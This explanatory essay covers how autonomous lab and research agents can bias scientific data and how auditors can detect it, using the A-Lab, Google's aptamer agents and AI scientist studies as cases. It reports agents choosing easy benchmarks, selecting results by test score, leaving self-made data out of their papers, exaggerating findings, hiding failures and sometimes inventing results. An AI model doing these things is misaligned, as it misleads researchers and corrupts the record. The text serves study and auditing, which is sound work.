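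The active-learning program combined calculated energies with the results of earlier reactions. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, got stuck at two intermediate products that would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by turning into the target. The program tried other ingredients and found an intermediate that would release 77 thousandths. Further heating gave a product that was 75% target, and the laboratory stopped there. The program could also skip recipes whose outcome it could infer from earlier reactions, which removed up to 80% of the possible experiments for some targets.

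The A-Lab used a collection of specialised programs. It now also has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, according to Sisson.

### The 2023 claims and the critique

According to Chemistry World's summary, the original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, at about 21 experiments a day. Staff made two more compounds by reheating failed samples themselves.

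Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. They scored the 36 compounds that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, and found at least one of these faults in the analysis of 35:

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
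| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common fault concerns disorder. In real crystals, similar metals often share the same positions at random, but the Materials Project gives each element its own positions. An ordered crystal's X-ray diffraction pattern may have extra peaks or peaks of different heights compared with a disordered one, but these differences are hard to detect when the metals have nearly the same number of electrons.

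The data were clear for Mg₃NiO₄. An ordered crystal should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern had none there. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's 4.214 to nickel oxide's 4.172. One would expect this width if three parts magnesium and one part nickel were mixed at random, and chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the patterns of the ordered compound and the known one are so similar that the data could not distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known compound because nothing in the data required a new one. This is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered compound was absent.

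Leeman and colleagues also criticised the A-Lab's team for looking for evidence that the target was present without also asking whether known materials could explain the pattern. Players of Wason's game make a similar mistake when they test only triples that fit their guess. The critique is limited because Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the data from published graphs and did not have the instrument's settings. They don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive.

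### The defence and the correction

The A-Lab's team published a correction in January 2026, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. In this *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. Leeman and colleagues had traced that compound to a 1970 report. The team then refitted the patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Referees reviewed the new analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues scored.

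Helix describes a 12% misattribution rate. That figure seems to be based on the drop from 41 to 36 compounds, but the correction does not show that any of those five compounds was misidentified. Four cases are undecided, and the fifth compound was in the training data.

The team defends its treatment of disorder by arguing that calculations of this kind can't represent a position shared by two metals. They therefore count a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. They also say that in all 36 confirmed cases, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, although many samples contained prominent by-products.

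Much of the dispute is about what counts as success. The team counts a random mixture with the composition Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a known material. But purity matters under either definition. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ using only known materials, namely leftover ingredients, 44% BaSnO₃ and 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the target's composition, so the team could count it as the target, but 21% by weight is far below the 50% at which the A-Lab was supposed to stop. If that fit is right, the laboratory stopped looking for a better recipe because it overestimated the yield.

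The claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials has not held up. There is better support for the narrower claim that it usually made something with the target's composition and basic structure, but much of that support comes from the team's own reanalysis.

### Where the prediction entered the reading

The network's training set included the predicted structure. This was unavoidable, because a program can't recognise a compound without information about its expected pattern. The refinement program was a weaker safeguard than it may seem. It started from the crystals the network had named and was rewarded for a closer match. It could also change a crystal's dimensions by up to 10%, which leaves room to stretch a wrong structure until its peaks line up. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for comparison, differ by only 1%. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplementary information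 that they trained the program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

When the automatic fit was poor and people suspected disorder, they also replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and refitted the data. This part of the problem therefore arose outside the closed loop.

The reading also determined what the laboratory did next. The laboratory stopped working on a target after a yield above 50%, so a false success would have prevented the experiments that might have exposed it, while a false failure would have led to another attempt.

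The four inconclusive compounds are the clearest sign that the software's interpretation of the patterns favored the predicted material. Known materials could have produced similar patterns, but the A-Lab reported the target each time. However, the correction gives these figures only for reported successes. If the software sometimes rejected the target in equally unclear cases, those cases would be among the 17 failures. One could test for a real preference by scanning powders that can't contain the target and counting how often a network trained on the target reports it.

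There is also little evidence that the adaptive choice of experiments caused the errors. Recipes from the literature-trained models produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, and active learning accounted for the other six. The dispute is mostly about how the laboratory interpreted its data, not which data it collected.

### False binders in a Google experiment

The Google system that mistook a molecule for an improvement is a more encouraging case. Google Research announced the project on 16 October 2026 in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, and *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. They targeted two proteins, thrombin and myoglobin, over three main rounds of roughly 1,000 designs. Staff attached each protein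 to magnetic beads, added the DNA, washed away what didn't stick and sequenced the rest.

DNA can also stick to the bead or to proteins in general. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the myoglobin designs were G-quadruplexes, a compact fold common among published aptamers. The share of the pool with at least twofold enrichment on the myoglobin beads rose from 6.5% in the first round to 12.4% in the second, so the designs appeared to be improving. But after correction for sticking to bare beads, the success rate of new myoglobin designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%. Of the binders in the comparison, 19.1% were specific to myoglobin, down from 75.0%.

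Cutts and four colleagues designed and ran the assay, including these controls, which tested the DNA on bare beads and on beads carrying the other protein. The controls were already part of the assay, although the news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) gives the impression that they came after the apparent success. The agent interpreted the controls from the raw counts, without any human analysis. It wrote its own correction for the bare beads and found that 97% of the strands that bound to the wrong protein were G-quadruplexes.

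For the third round, the agents cut G-quadruplexes to about 28% of the myoglobin designs. Of the roughly 397 designs with other folds, 180 bound to myoglobin (45%), compared with 4 of about 152 G-quadruplexes (3%). Both groups went through the same assay at the same time, so comparing them is better evidence for the agent's diagnosis than comparing rounds. Specificity recovered to 72.4%.

The effect of the feedback is less certain because Google had no comparison group of agents that designed new strands without seeing results, and it switched to different agent software after the first round. The staff tested strands individually only against thrombin. Two thrombin designs that the pooled assay had enriched about 5-fold and 10-fold showed almost no binding on their own. The best new myoglobin design was enriched only about 12-fold, so the myoglobin binders may be specific but weak.

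A classifier trained on the project's early results, before the correction for bare beads, learned to favour strands with runs of the base guanine, which form G-quadruplexes. Its predictions for later pools were worse than guessing. Cutts and colleagues warn that active learning on such data will converge on experimental artefacts. Without the controls, an agent could make more G-quadruplexes each round, see more DNA stick, and take this as confirmation.

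The A-Lab had no routine measurement that, like the bare bead, would come out differently if the most plausible rival explanation were true. Neutron diffraction might have worked for some of its compounds, because it can distinguish metals that scatter X-rays similarly.

### Which objects a telescope follows up

Astronomical surveys photograph the sky repeatedly and find far more changing objects than astronomers can study in detail. To identify one with confidence, astronomers usually need a spectrum, which shows how its light is spread across wavelengths. Software can rank the candidates and decide which ones get a spectrum. An exploding star fades, so if the software doesn't select it, there may be no later chance to take its spectrum, just as a collision discarded by a collider trigger can't be recovered.

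The selection function is the probability that a survey observes an object of a given kind. For an object of type k and brightness m, one can write it as

S(k, m) = P(observed | k, m)

"Observed" can mean that the survey detected the object or that the object also received a spectrum. In the second case, S is the probability of detection multiplied by the probability that a detected object receives a spectrum.

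Astronomers estimate the first probability by adding artificial objects to real images and running the usual detection software. If the software finds 700 out of 1,000 at some brightness, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. They can estimate the second by running the ranking software on simulated objects and using a record of when telescopes were available. Both methods work only for kinds of object that someone has thought to simulate. People's choices are harder to reproduce unless they recorded their reasons.

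Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey detects 6,000 type Ia supernovae, which astronomers use to measure distances, and 4,000 explosions of other types. The software prioritizes type Ia, so it requests spectra for 10% of those and 2.5% of the others. This gives 600 and 100 spectra, so type Ia supernovae make up 86% of the followed-up sample, compared with 60% of the detected objects. If a classifier trained on that sample is given an object that fits both groups equally well, it will put the chance of type Ia at 86% when it should be 60%. Dividing each spectrum count by its selection probability recovers the original 6,000 and 4,000.

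Selection by brightness is harder to correct. Faint objects need longer exposures, so software designed to collect many spectra will favour bright ones. Many faint objects are also far away, and the expansion of the universe makes their light redder, so a classifier trained on nearby explosions may not recognise the same type at a distance. If no faint objects receive spectra, weighting cannot help because the training set has no faint examples to weight.

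The usual accuracy test can hide this problem. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of bright objects and 70% of faint ones. If 90% of the objects with spectra are bright, it will score 92.5% on a test set drawn from them. But if only 20% of all detected objects are bright, its accuracy across all of them is 75%.

If the survey also uses the classifier to choose the next targets, the error can become self-confirming, because a type wrongly scored as uninteresting will receive few spectra. Random follow-up would help, but many of the candidates would be faint, and each faint one would take observing time that could have gone to several bright ones.

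## What reaches the published record

A classifier trained on the supernovae that software selected for follow-up inherits the software's selection bias. Published papers can mislead in a similar way because they usually report only some of the experiments behind them. Some agents now also write whole papers, so they influence both what gets measured and what gets reported.

### What two AI scientist systems left out of their papers

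Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. On a familiar task, a system might remember the answer or pick a dataset because it is popular, so they invented a new task. In it, a program sees a row of coloured shapes and decides whether the row fits a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They used this task to look for four faults.

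The first was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which a method is scored. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list for each run and asked the system to choose four. Each dataset came with the best score of an earlier method, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored these scores. In 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 used the scores. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when they removed the scores. Only about a third of its research plans named any datasets. Easy datasets raise a method's accuracy, though they also make the earlier score harder to beat.

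To detect data leakage, in which a method learns from the test data, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Without leakage, a method should average no more than 80% or 70% accuracy, respectively. The researchers found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% accuracy in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a subset of the data or made its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

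The test for metric misuse let each system choose between two equally reasonable accuracy scores, with the labels corrupted so that one looked worse. Neither system seemed to favor the more flattering score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither.

The last fault was post-hoc selection, or choosing what to report based on its test result. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and asked each system to pick one. They then reversed the test scores and asked again. Each condition had 200 trials.

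| System | Picked the version with the best training and validation scores | Picked the version with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Test scores clearly influenced both systems, but the experiment does not show how much this inflates a published result. The winner's curse is stronger when the test is small. If five methods are all 70% accurate and their test errors are independent, the highest score will on average be too high by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test cases and about five points with 100. Developers could prevent this by hiding the test results until the system has made its choice.

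These faults are hard to find from a paper alone. For each fault, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The team had inserted some of the faults by hand.

Both systems date from 2025 and used models that are now old, so these percentages may not describe current agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, from August 2026, covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but it uses a different design, so it cannot show whether the same faults have become rarer.

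### An agent that made its own data

That study gave agents 100 tasks taken from published research. For each task, the agent received the background and the question but not the paper's answer. Eight combinations of model and software attempted every task, making 800 runs in total.

In one run, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro generated its own data to study how accurately a program could detect slips in a signal. In the first version of the data, the slips had amplitudes of 0.4 to 1.2, and accuracy reached 100%. In a later version, the amplitude was about 0.15 and the signals were noisy. No model exceeded 85% accuracy on this version, and the agent reported that its hypothesis had been refuted. It said its synthetic data could plausibly be harder than real data, but then dismissed the idea with arguments that did not address it.

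Making the data harder after a perfect score can be sensible, since a test that every method passes cannot separate good methods from bad ones. The mistake was to treat the second result as evidence about real slips. In a simplified version, half of the readings contain a slip, which raises the reading by a, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The best possible accuracy is then

Φ(a / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If σ is 0.1, accuracy is above 99.9% for a = 0.8 and only 77% for a = 0.15. Whoever chooses a and σ has chosen the answer.

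An AI judge read the logs, code, data and report of each run and labelled its failures. These are some of the rates:

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating findings while hiding negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Circular validation, such as testing a model on its own synthetic output, or reliance on shortcuts | 69.0% |
| Noticing contrary evidence but ignoring it in the conclusions | 60.8% |
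| Confirmation bias, the label given to the slip study | 32.2% |

The rates are probably too high because the judge was told to list 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program generally sent back reviews with fewer than 28 and required at least five more. The judge's labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs, but the experts used the same rubric. Stronger models avoided some failures more often. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. But exaggeration and circular validation were among the ten most common failures for every model.

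### How unpublished failures mislead the next agent

Suppose a recipe works 20% of the time, and laboratories publish every success but only one failure in ten. For every 100 attempts, the literature will contain 20 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 71%. An agent that reads these papers will prefer this recipe to a rival whose published and true success rates are both 50%. If the recipe fails, the agent learns something, but the next agent probably won't hear about it. As long as agents publish failures as rarely as people do, the published rate will stay at 71% however many of them try the recipe. The result is something like a self-confirming belief, even though each agent responds sensibly to what it has read.

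People already steer the literature towards familiar choices, as the Haverford chemists found with their reagents. Agents learn from that literature in training and read more of it while they work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes two mathematicians who found that GPT-5 Pro was often overconfident about existing methods. They were not surprised, because papers rarely discuss why an obvious strategy fails.

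Trehan and Chopra had agents attempt four machine learning studies. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted the fourth. If they had not written up all four attempts, the literature would contain only the accepted paper, with no sign of the three failures. The accepted paper mostly reported a negative result about a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the reviewers praised it for that. So a negative finding can get published if it makes a complete story, but an abandoned project usually leaves nothing to publish.

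### Estimates of the missing null results

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put numbers on this problem. The paper defines a "null result gap" for published hypotheses:

Δ = P(presented as a success) − P(true)

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful and uses a project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated. The difference gives Δ = 0.56. The estimates of Δ for drug discovery and cancer biology, also based on replication projects, are 0.60 and 0.35.

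Chauhan acknowledges that these figures are rough. A true finding can fail to replicate by chance, so the replication rate is not the same as the share of true hypotheses. The drug discovery estimate relies heavily on preclinical cancer studies, of which one team reproduced 11 of 53. Two estimates for such similar research differ by 0.25, which suggests they depend a lot on which studies people tried to replicate.

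The gap also doesn't count missing null results, so a literature can omit most of them and still be mostly right about what it reports. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. They get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If they publish only these, 875 results are missing and Δ is 0.36. Now suppose that 500 hypotheses are true but the chance of detecting a true effect is only 40%. The researchers get 200 true positives and 25 false ones, so 775 results are missing, but Δ is only 0.11.

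More direct evidence comes from following a known set of studies to see which get published. Chauhan cites a 2014 study of social science experiments that found strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results.

Chauhan then argues that AI systems amplify the gap at three stages. They find mostly positive papers, summarise them too confidently, and favour positive claims when they evaluate the result. The assumed effects multiply to about 2.18 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). Related research suggested these numbers, but nobody measured them in a working AI scientist. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation could never show that a system reduces the gap. For psychology, the calculation gives 1.22, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the result an index.

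A better argument for concern is that AI-written papers can become evidence for later agents. Chauhan warns that one system may cite another's claim as independent confirmation, even though neither ran a new experiment. In the recipe example, repeated claims of this kind could push the apparent success rate above 71%. Corrections can also arrive late. The A-Lab's correction appeared at least two years after the original paper.

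### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers AI tools in general, not agents that choose experiments. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, and used a language model to identify 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Most of these used conventional machine learning, such as support vector machines or image-recognition networks.

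They then used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. For samples of papers from the same field, they measured the "diameter" of the space the points covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

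Hao and colleagues plausibly suggest that AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data, but their comparison does not establish this. Scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who already worked on crowded, data-rich topics had more reason to. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could make them look more alike. Even if AI papers do cover a narrower range of topics, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but in the main text they more cautiously describe an association.

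AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins. After researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021, basic research on proteins with no previous structural information rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had a known structure. Because the release was sudden, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not. Early-stage drug development showed no such shift. AlphaFold2 may have broadened research because it supplied information about neglected proteins, whereas many other AI methods work best where data are already plentiful.

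There is a little evidence on agents that choose their own research questions. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran the same model twice with nearly the same instructions about what to study. Each run proposed 15 questions, and seven from one run matched questions from the other, although neither run had access to the other's output. Changing a sentence or two about the research area coincided with large shifts in topic. If many laboratories gave one model similar instructions, they might get many similar studies, but two runs are too few to show how common this would be.

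### No direct measurement yet

Nobody appears to have measured how much agents' choice of data distorts the scientific record. The experiments on AI scientist systems examined test runs, and the estimates of publication bias describe a literature written mostly by people. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing conclusions drawn from a database that agents helped fill with those drawn from a random sample of the same candidate pool and from data that people chose.

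### How agents could improve the record

Writing up a failed experiment takes time and rarely helps a career, so people have little reason to do it. An agent can log every attempt automatically. In the recipe example, suppose agents make another 100 attempts and publish all of them, 20 successes and 80 failures. Adding these to the 20 successes and 8 failures already published lowers the published success rate from 71% to 31%, much closer to the true 20%.

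Fujimura built a system that works this way. Its instructions tell the agent to submit negative results and failures as they are. The agent commits its plans before running the experiments, and it can add to its records but is not supposed to change them. A model from another company reruns each study from these records before the agent revises the paper. Fujimura reported all five evaluation runs and the 13 development runs before them. By contrast, researchers picked the most promising outputs of The AI Scientist v2 to submit to a workshop. The decision to count Fujimura's pilot run among the five came after three of the later results were known, a small flaw that the report discloses.

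All five runs produced a paper, so they are a small test of how the system handles failure. They do show that complete reporting is practical, at least for studies that run on a laptop. Physical experiments cost more, but logging a failed reaction adds little to the cost of running it.

A log of failures is useful only if readers can tell why each attempt failed. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the coding agent ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and replaced the planned method with a simpler one, so the project failed without testing the original idea. If a database recorded only that the idea had failed, later agents might avoid it for no good reason. Chauhan proposes that each entry include the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome and the effect size with its uncertainty. For this project, the entry would also have to state which method the agent actually ran,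 since it differed from the plan.

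## Auditing which data an agent collected

A log like Fujimura's lists every experiment an agent ran, but not the others it could have run or how likely it was to run them. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the log alone whether the results represent the target distribution. The auditor can take new measurements at random, or try to correct the agent's data using better records of how the agent chose them.

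### The records an auditor needs

To judge how an agent selected its data, an auditor needs four things:

- the candidate pool at the time of each choice
- the probability that the agent would pick each candidate
- the rule that decided when to stop
- the data that the agent discarded

Web companies have the same problem when software decides what to show each visitor. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that starts recording at the moment of decision and logs the situation, the action, the action's probability and the result. A log of only the final outcome can be misleading. For example, editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock a story in place, which can override the software's choice, and typical systems then record only the editors' story. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it logged the plate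 its robot ran but not the different plate the agent had proposed.

Discarded data are the easiest of the four to keep. For example, the system in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) counts the experiments that its agent kept or discarded and those that crashed. A language-model agent does not naturally produce the other three.

An AI research agent usually proposes an experiment without listing the alternatives. If asked for a list afterwards, it will write one, but that list may not match what it considered at the time. An agent can instead choose from a list fixed in advance, as in *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026). Guo's rule scores each experiment by how much the competing hypotheses disagree about its result, and always selects the one with the highest score. An auditor can see which pair of hypotheses contributed most to that score, and so why the experiment was chosen,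 but the other experiments had no chance of selection, so there is no overlap.

The probability that an agent would choose a given experiment is harder to get. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, but countless texts, with different reasoning and wording, can propose the same experiment, and nobody can add up all their probabilities. With random sampling switched off, the model picks one experiment with certainty. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, treat the probabilities behind logged agent runs as unknown and generally intractable, partly because one log can mix several models, prompts and versions. An auditor can estimate the probability of a single text by feeding it back through the model, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) cautions that the estimate's reliability depends on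 how the provider built its interface.

Another option is to fit a statistical model to the agent's past choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health-coaching agent. The model's estimates of which tool the agent would use had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 20% into an estimate of 4% or 36%. The result's weight, which is one divided by the probability, would then be 25 or 2.8 instead of 5.

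A written stopping rule may not describe what the agent does. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents recognised almost every result as useless, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Telling the smaller models their budget made them stop at the deadline, and doubling the budget from 8 actions to 16 doubled the number of actions they took before stopping. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and the agents followed it reliably only when the surrounding software enforced it by allowing no action except answering.

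An auditor who accepts the likelihood principle might think the stopping rule is irrelevant. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian version of that idea to decide how many questions to ask when testing a language model. But it warns that choosing the questions adaptively, or a change in the model during the test, can undermine the decision to stop.

### Checking a conclusion at random settings

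An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by checking the agent's conclusions against an audit sample, a set of observations chosen at random and independently of the agent's hypothesis. The auditor needs to know the candidate pool, but not the agent's selection probabilities or stopping rule.

The straight-line agent shows how this works. Suppose it is certain that y = x, while the truth is y = x² and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. The auditor draws ten settings uniformly between 0 and 1, measures y at each, and calculates

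χ² = Σ (y − x)² / σ²

If the agent were right, each term would average 1, so the total would average 10. The total would exceed 29.6 only once in a thousand audits, which makes 29.6 a cautious threshold for rejecting the agent's line. Because the agent is wrong, each term also includes the squared gap between the line and the curve. This squared gap, (x − x²)², averages 1/30 over the interval, and dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives 3.33. Each term then averages 4.33, so the expected total is about 43.

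The total varies from one audit to the next, so ten checks would expose the error roughly 83% of the time, and twenty would expose it about 99% of the time. A thousand more measurements at x = 1 would not reveal it.

A high χ² may mean that the agent has the wrong curve or that the instrument is noisier than assumed. Repeating a few measurements at the same setting can distinguish these explanations, because the repeats would agree closely if only the curve were wrong.

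The agent has to commit to its prediction before it sees the audit results. If it revises its curve to fit them, the auditor needs new random checks to test the revision. One safeguard is to keep the audit data out of the agent's reach. In the economics project, the researchers assembled the data for the final check only after the agent had finished its search. But this means the agent cannot learn from its mistake until the campaign is over. A laboratory could instead show the agent some of the random results as it works and hold back the rest.

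### Who should draw the sample

Language models are often bad at choosing at random, so the simplest approach, asking the agent to pick ten settings at random, may not produce a random sample. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Newer models vary. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models chose numbers almost uniformly between −10 and 10, but a Claude 4.6 model gave the same number every time.

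For an audit, a model's bias toward options it likes is worse than a bias toward a number such as 42. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. How often GPT-5.5 chose an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked that activity. When it could read a clock to get a random number, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided which activity the number stood for after seeing it. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

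Nobody has shown that agents favour experiments in the same way, but the risk is easy to avoid. An ordinary random number generator outside the agent can draw the settings from the listed pool, and the laboratory's software can run them without letting the agent veto or redraw any.

### How many random checks to require

The power of an audit depends mainly on the number of random checks, not on their share of the campaign. Ten checks are 10% of a campaign of 100 experiments but only 0.03% of a campaign of 36,000, like the one at Ginkgo. Checking a fixed percentage could therefore mean too few checks in a short campaign and more than necessary in a long one.

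Random experiments may hinder the agent's search less than they seem to. De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *Greed is Good*, tested searches that usually measured where the predicted result was best but occasionally picked a setting at random. On ten test problems with up to ten variables, these searches generally did at least as well as standard Bayesian optimisation, and did better when there were many variables. According to *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011), the random share should be small enough not to interfere with the search but large enough to stop it getting stuck. Both papers concern the search for the best setting. One of the two schemes De Ath and colleagues proposed also draws its random picks only from settings that already look promising, which would not provide overlap.

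The best share of uniform sampling can be much larger when the aim is to estimate an average. In the usual method, a model predicts every result and the researcher measures some items to correct the predictions. If the model's prediction for an item is off by e and the researcher measures that item with probability π, the item contributes about e²/π to the variance. When the researcher mostly measures items for which the model's predictions are uncertain, a confident mistake will have a small π and can ruin the estimate. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) mixes in some uniform sampling to keep every π above zero.

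*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows how to choose the mixture. With a good enough estimate of the model's errors, its method does at least as well as uniform sampling in large samples. The paper also gives a more cautious version for when that estimate is poor. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixture for an uncertainty-based rule was typically three quarters uniform sampling. OPAL's own rule needed little extra randomness, so the best share of uniform sampling depends heavily on the acquisition rule.

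Small audit samples also miss rare problems. If the agent is wrong about 1% of the pool, ten random checks have a 9.6% chance of including any of that 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 checks. The random samples that physicists keep at colliders have the same weakness. An auditor who can divide the pool into regions in advance, for example by ingredient, can draw a few checks from each. This helps only if the rare problem makes up a large part of one region.

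If a mistake covers a fraction f of the pool, about 3/f checks give a 95% chance of including it at least once. A laboratory could therefore set the number of checks by deciding the smallest error or region it is unwilling to miss.

### Correcting a document search

Sometimes an auditor has only the data that the agent collected. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for this situation in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, for agents that search documents and write a report. Such a report can cite every source accurately and still mislead if the agent read mostly one side of the evidence.

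They start with a fixed pool of N documents, each with a score Y between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it). The auditor wants to know the pool target, the average score of all N documents. The simplest estimate is the average score of the documents the agent read. Instead, Xiao and colleagues predict a score m for every document before the search, then use the documents the agent read to correct those predictions. If the agent can read up to K documents, one per round, the estimate is

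θ̂ = m̄ + (1/K) Σₜ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N qₜ rₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool, and Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document read in round t. The agent chose that document with probability qₜ and continued the search as far as round t with probability rₜ. Dividing the prediction errors by these probabilities is inverse-probability weighting, extended to account for stopping.

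If a pool contains a supporting document with a score of 1 and another document with a score of −1, the pool target is 0. In this example, the prediction for each document is 0, and the agent reads one document, with an 80% chance of picking the supporting one. Over many searches, the documents it reads have an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 when it reads the supporting document and −1/(2 × 0.2) = −2.5 when it reads the other. These estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the pool target. But the estimate from any single search is wrong, and −2.5 is outside the scoring scale.

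Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions:

- Someone fixes the predictions before the search starts.
- The recorded probabilities are the ones that the system really used.
- Whatever has happened so far, every document has some chance of selection.
- Every round has some chance of taking place.

The predictions don't need to be accurate, because the correction removes their average error. The proof works one round at a time. In any round the search reaches, the expected weighted error equals the pool's average error, and dividing by rₜ compensates for searches that stopped earlier.

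To meet the second condition, Xiao and colleagues moved the choice of documents out of the language model. The model writes the search queries, but a separate program draws each document with known probabilities. In one experiment, the program also drew at random whether to stop, and the model's advice set the probability at either 75% or 10%. The laboratory therefore has to build the agent so that it can be audited, because the method does not recover the hidden probabilities of an ordinary agent.

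### Results on reviews and on a public agent

Single searches are noisy, so Xiao and colleagues keep only part of the correction and limit the result to between −1 and 1. This version, which they call CESS, has less variance but is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

The first test used 200 medical review questions with a total of 3,169 studies. Two language models each ran four-round searches on every question, with the studies in three different orders. The second test used a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debate topics, and the estimates were scored after the agent had selected two documents. The table gives the average distance from the pool target.

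| Estimate | Review questions | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
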